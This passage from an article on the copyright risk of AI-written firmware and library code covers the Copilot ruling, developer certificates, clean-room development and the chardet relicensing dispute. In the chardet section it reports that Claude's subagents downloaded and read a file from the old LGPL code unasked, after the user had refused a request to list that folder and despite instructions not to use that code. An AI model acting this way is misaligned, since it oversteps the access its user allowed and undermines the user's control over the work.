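Copilot's owners won only on the missing notices. The court did not rule that anyone may publish a copied function. The programmers never claimed that Copilot's output infringed their copyright, as EFF (2025) noted while the appeal was pending. Their lawsuit also includes two claims for breach of contract that were not part of the appeal.

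Before the ruling, Bersh (2026) argued in the *Stanford Law Review* that Section 1202 should apply to language models only when the output exactly matches the training data, and that courts should decide the larger dispute over AI under copyright law itself. A federal court in New York may do so in a case the publisher Ziff Davis brought against OpenAI. In December 2025, the judge ruled only that it was plausible enough for the case to continue that OpenAI's output infringes Ziff Davis's copyright and that OpenAI deliberately removed copyright information, according to Sookman (2025).

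Other cases concern the training itself. A California judge found that Meta's training on authors' books was fair use, an American exception that allows some copying without permission. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the authors have asked to appeal, pointing to conflicting rulings. These cases matter less to Libreboot because a contributor could still infringe copyright by submitting a long passage that a model had copied, even if the company trained that model lawfully.

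### What contributors certify

Coreboot, like the Linux kernel, requires contributors to sign the Developer Certificate of Origin. Linux developers introduced it in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that Linux contained its code. Contributors certify that they wrote the code at least partly themselves and have the right to submit it, or that it builds on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable free licence. They can also pass on code from someone who has certified the same.

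This works well for people who know where their code came from. A contributor who submits a model's output may honestly believe it is original, but cannot trace where it came from. If the model wrote all the code, it is also doubtful that the contributor wrote it even "in part". The kernel's rules still allow such patches.

The signature identifies whom a project should ask if somebody complains, and it discourages careless copying. But it does not give anyone rights to someone else's code. Under American law, people who distribute infringing code can be liable even if they did not know it was infringing. Libreboot would therefore share the legal risk if it took infringing code from coreboot, although a copyright owner would probably ask a small project to remove the code before suing.

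### The clean-room method

A replacement for a manufacturer's firmware has a more obvious possible owner. The developer, or the model, has usually studied the original program closely.

Copyright covers how a program is written but not what it does, so anyone may write a different program that does the same job. The clean-room method is a way to prove that they wrote it independently. One team studies the original and describes what it does without including any of its code. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the description. If some passages are alike, the second team cannot have copied them directly. Compaq used this method in 1982 to write its own version of the IBM PC's firmware, which let it sell compatible computers.

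American law does not require a clean room. To prove copying, a copyright owner normally has to show that the developer had access to the original and that the new program is substantially similar in the parts that copyright covers. A clean room makes access much harder to prove, but developers without one can still win if the programs are different enough.

Heymans's X61 port was not a clean-room project, because the agent examined the manufacturer's firmware and also helped write the replacement. If the developers of the Kaby Lake code used AI in the same way, their work wasn't a clean-room project either. A person who reads disassembled firmware and then writes its replacement also fails the clean-room standard.

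### The chardet dispute

A dispute from early 2026 shows how difficult the separation can be with a language model. Chardet is a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding, the system that represents its letters as numbers. Mark Pilgrim first released it in 2006 under the LGPL, which is less restrictive than the GPL but still requires modified versions of a library to stay under the same licence. The LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, rewrote it with Claude in five days and released the result under the MIT licence.

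Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Pilgrim wrote that the maintainers had "ample exposure" to the old code and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*).

In an account based on his conversation logs, Blanchard calls the process an approximation of a clean room. He wrote the requirements, and Claude started from an empty repository with instructions not to use LGPL code. But Blanchard knew the old program well, and Claude had learned about it in training. When asked to describe chardet from memory, Claude got most of the design right, although it made mistakes and invented names for parts that had none.

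Claude also looked for the original code. On the first day, one of its subagents (helper agents it starts for smaller tasks) tried to list the old code's folder, but Blanchard refused permission. Two days later, subagents downloaded a 567-line file from the previous version and read all of it without Blanchard asking them to. By then the main detection code was finished, and the session was about compatibility with older settings. Blanchard had written about 90% of the downloaded file himself.

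Blanchard then compared versions 6 and 7 with JPlag, a program that universities use to detect plagiarism. It found an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.3%, and the few matches were routine code such as import statements. Most earlier releases were more than 80% similar to the release before. A second program found larger overlaps in a few files, which Blanchard attributes to standard code, the shared interface and facts about encodings.

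These figures come from a party to the dispute, but others can repeat the measurements. The figures are strong evidence that Claude did not copy the text, but weaker evidence that the new program is independent. Corbet points out that a translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, yet most people would agree that it came from the original.

American courts can compare more than the literal text of two programs. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a federal appeals court in New York set out a test for doing this. A court breaks a program down into its structure and details, removes everything copyright does not cover, including ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires, and compares what is left. Blanchard argues that the new version of chardet would pass. The old version ran dozens of detectors in parallel, while the new one puts the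 text through a sequence of 12 stages.

Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to keep that licence. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any copyrightable material that survived from earlier versions (quoted in Willison, 2026). This was his informal opinion, and no court seems to have ruled on the dispute.

Blanchard later replaced the MIT licence with 0BSD, which imposes no conditions, partly to avoid the question of whether anyone owns AI-written code. Coreboot could not do the same without giving up copyleft.

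### Replacing firmware that a model has read

The closest American precedent is probably *Sony v. Connectix*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2000. Connectix copied the PlayStation's BIOS while developing a program that could run PlayStation games on a computer. The court considered this fair use because Connectix needed the copies to study how the BIOS worked and its finished product contained none of Sony's code. Reading a manufacturer's firmware to write a replacement is therefore not automatically illegal in the western United States. Blanchard acknowledges that none of the cases he relies on involved AI.

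The *Altai* test also helps firmware developers, because a court would probably treat much of memory initialisation as dictated by the hardware. But the manufacturer's programmers also made choices, such as how to divide the work into functions and how to search for the right signal delays. If a model translated Ghidra's reconstruction of the firmware into coreboot code line by line, many of those choices could remain in the new code under different names.

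European law is stricter in some ways. A 2009 EU directive allows people to decompile a program without permission if this is indispensable for making an independently written program work with others. They may examine only the parts they need and may not use the information to write a program that is substantially similar in its expression. A firmware replacement must work with the chips as well as with other software, so it is less clear how far this exception covers it. Manufacturers' licences may forbid reverse engineering, and courts do not always agree on when such terms are valid.

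Critics call AI output tainted because nobody can rule out that it contains someone else's code. They are right about that, and their concern is more specific when the model has just read a manufacturer's firmware than when the only possible source is its training data. Defenders answer that projects should judge the resulting code. Blanchard reports that Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, advised against rejecting AI-made programs over legal risk "at this time" if tests show little similarity to other works. The Software Freedom Conservancy also no longer recommends relying on bans alone. The defenders have the better argument for code like the chardet rewrite, which has published logs and measurements, but most patches come with neither.

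Rowe's argument that free code is better than a blob concerns users' freedom and doesn't reduce the legal risk. Intel permits coreboot users to redistribute its binary package, so the proprietary blob on a ThinkPad T480 is lawful. Distributing a replacement that copied Intel's code could be unlawful, even though users could inspect it. Intel probably has little to gain from suing volunteers over a 2018 laptop, but Libreboot could not count on that for newer hardware.

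Developers could reduce the risk by using AI in a process closer to a real clean room. One agent would read the firmware and describe which registers it uses, which values they accept and in what order. A person would check that the description contained no code. A second agent, on a computer without the firmware or internet access, would write the replacement. The developers would keep the logs and compare the replacement with the original firmware afterwards. The second agent's model would still retain whatever it had learned in training, and the process would take a hobbyist more time than Heymans's method. Coreboot would also get a written description of hardware whose makers have never published one.
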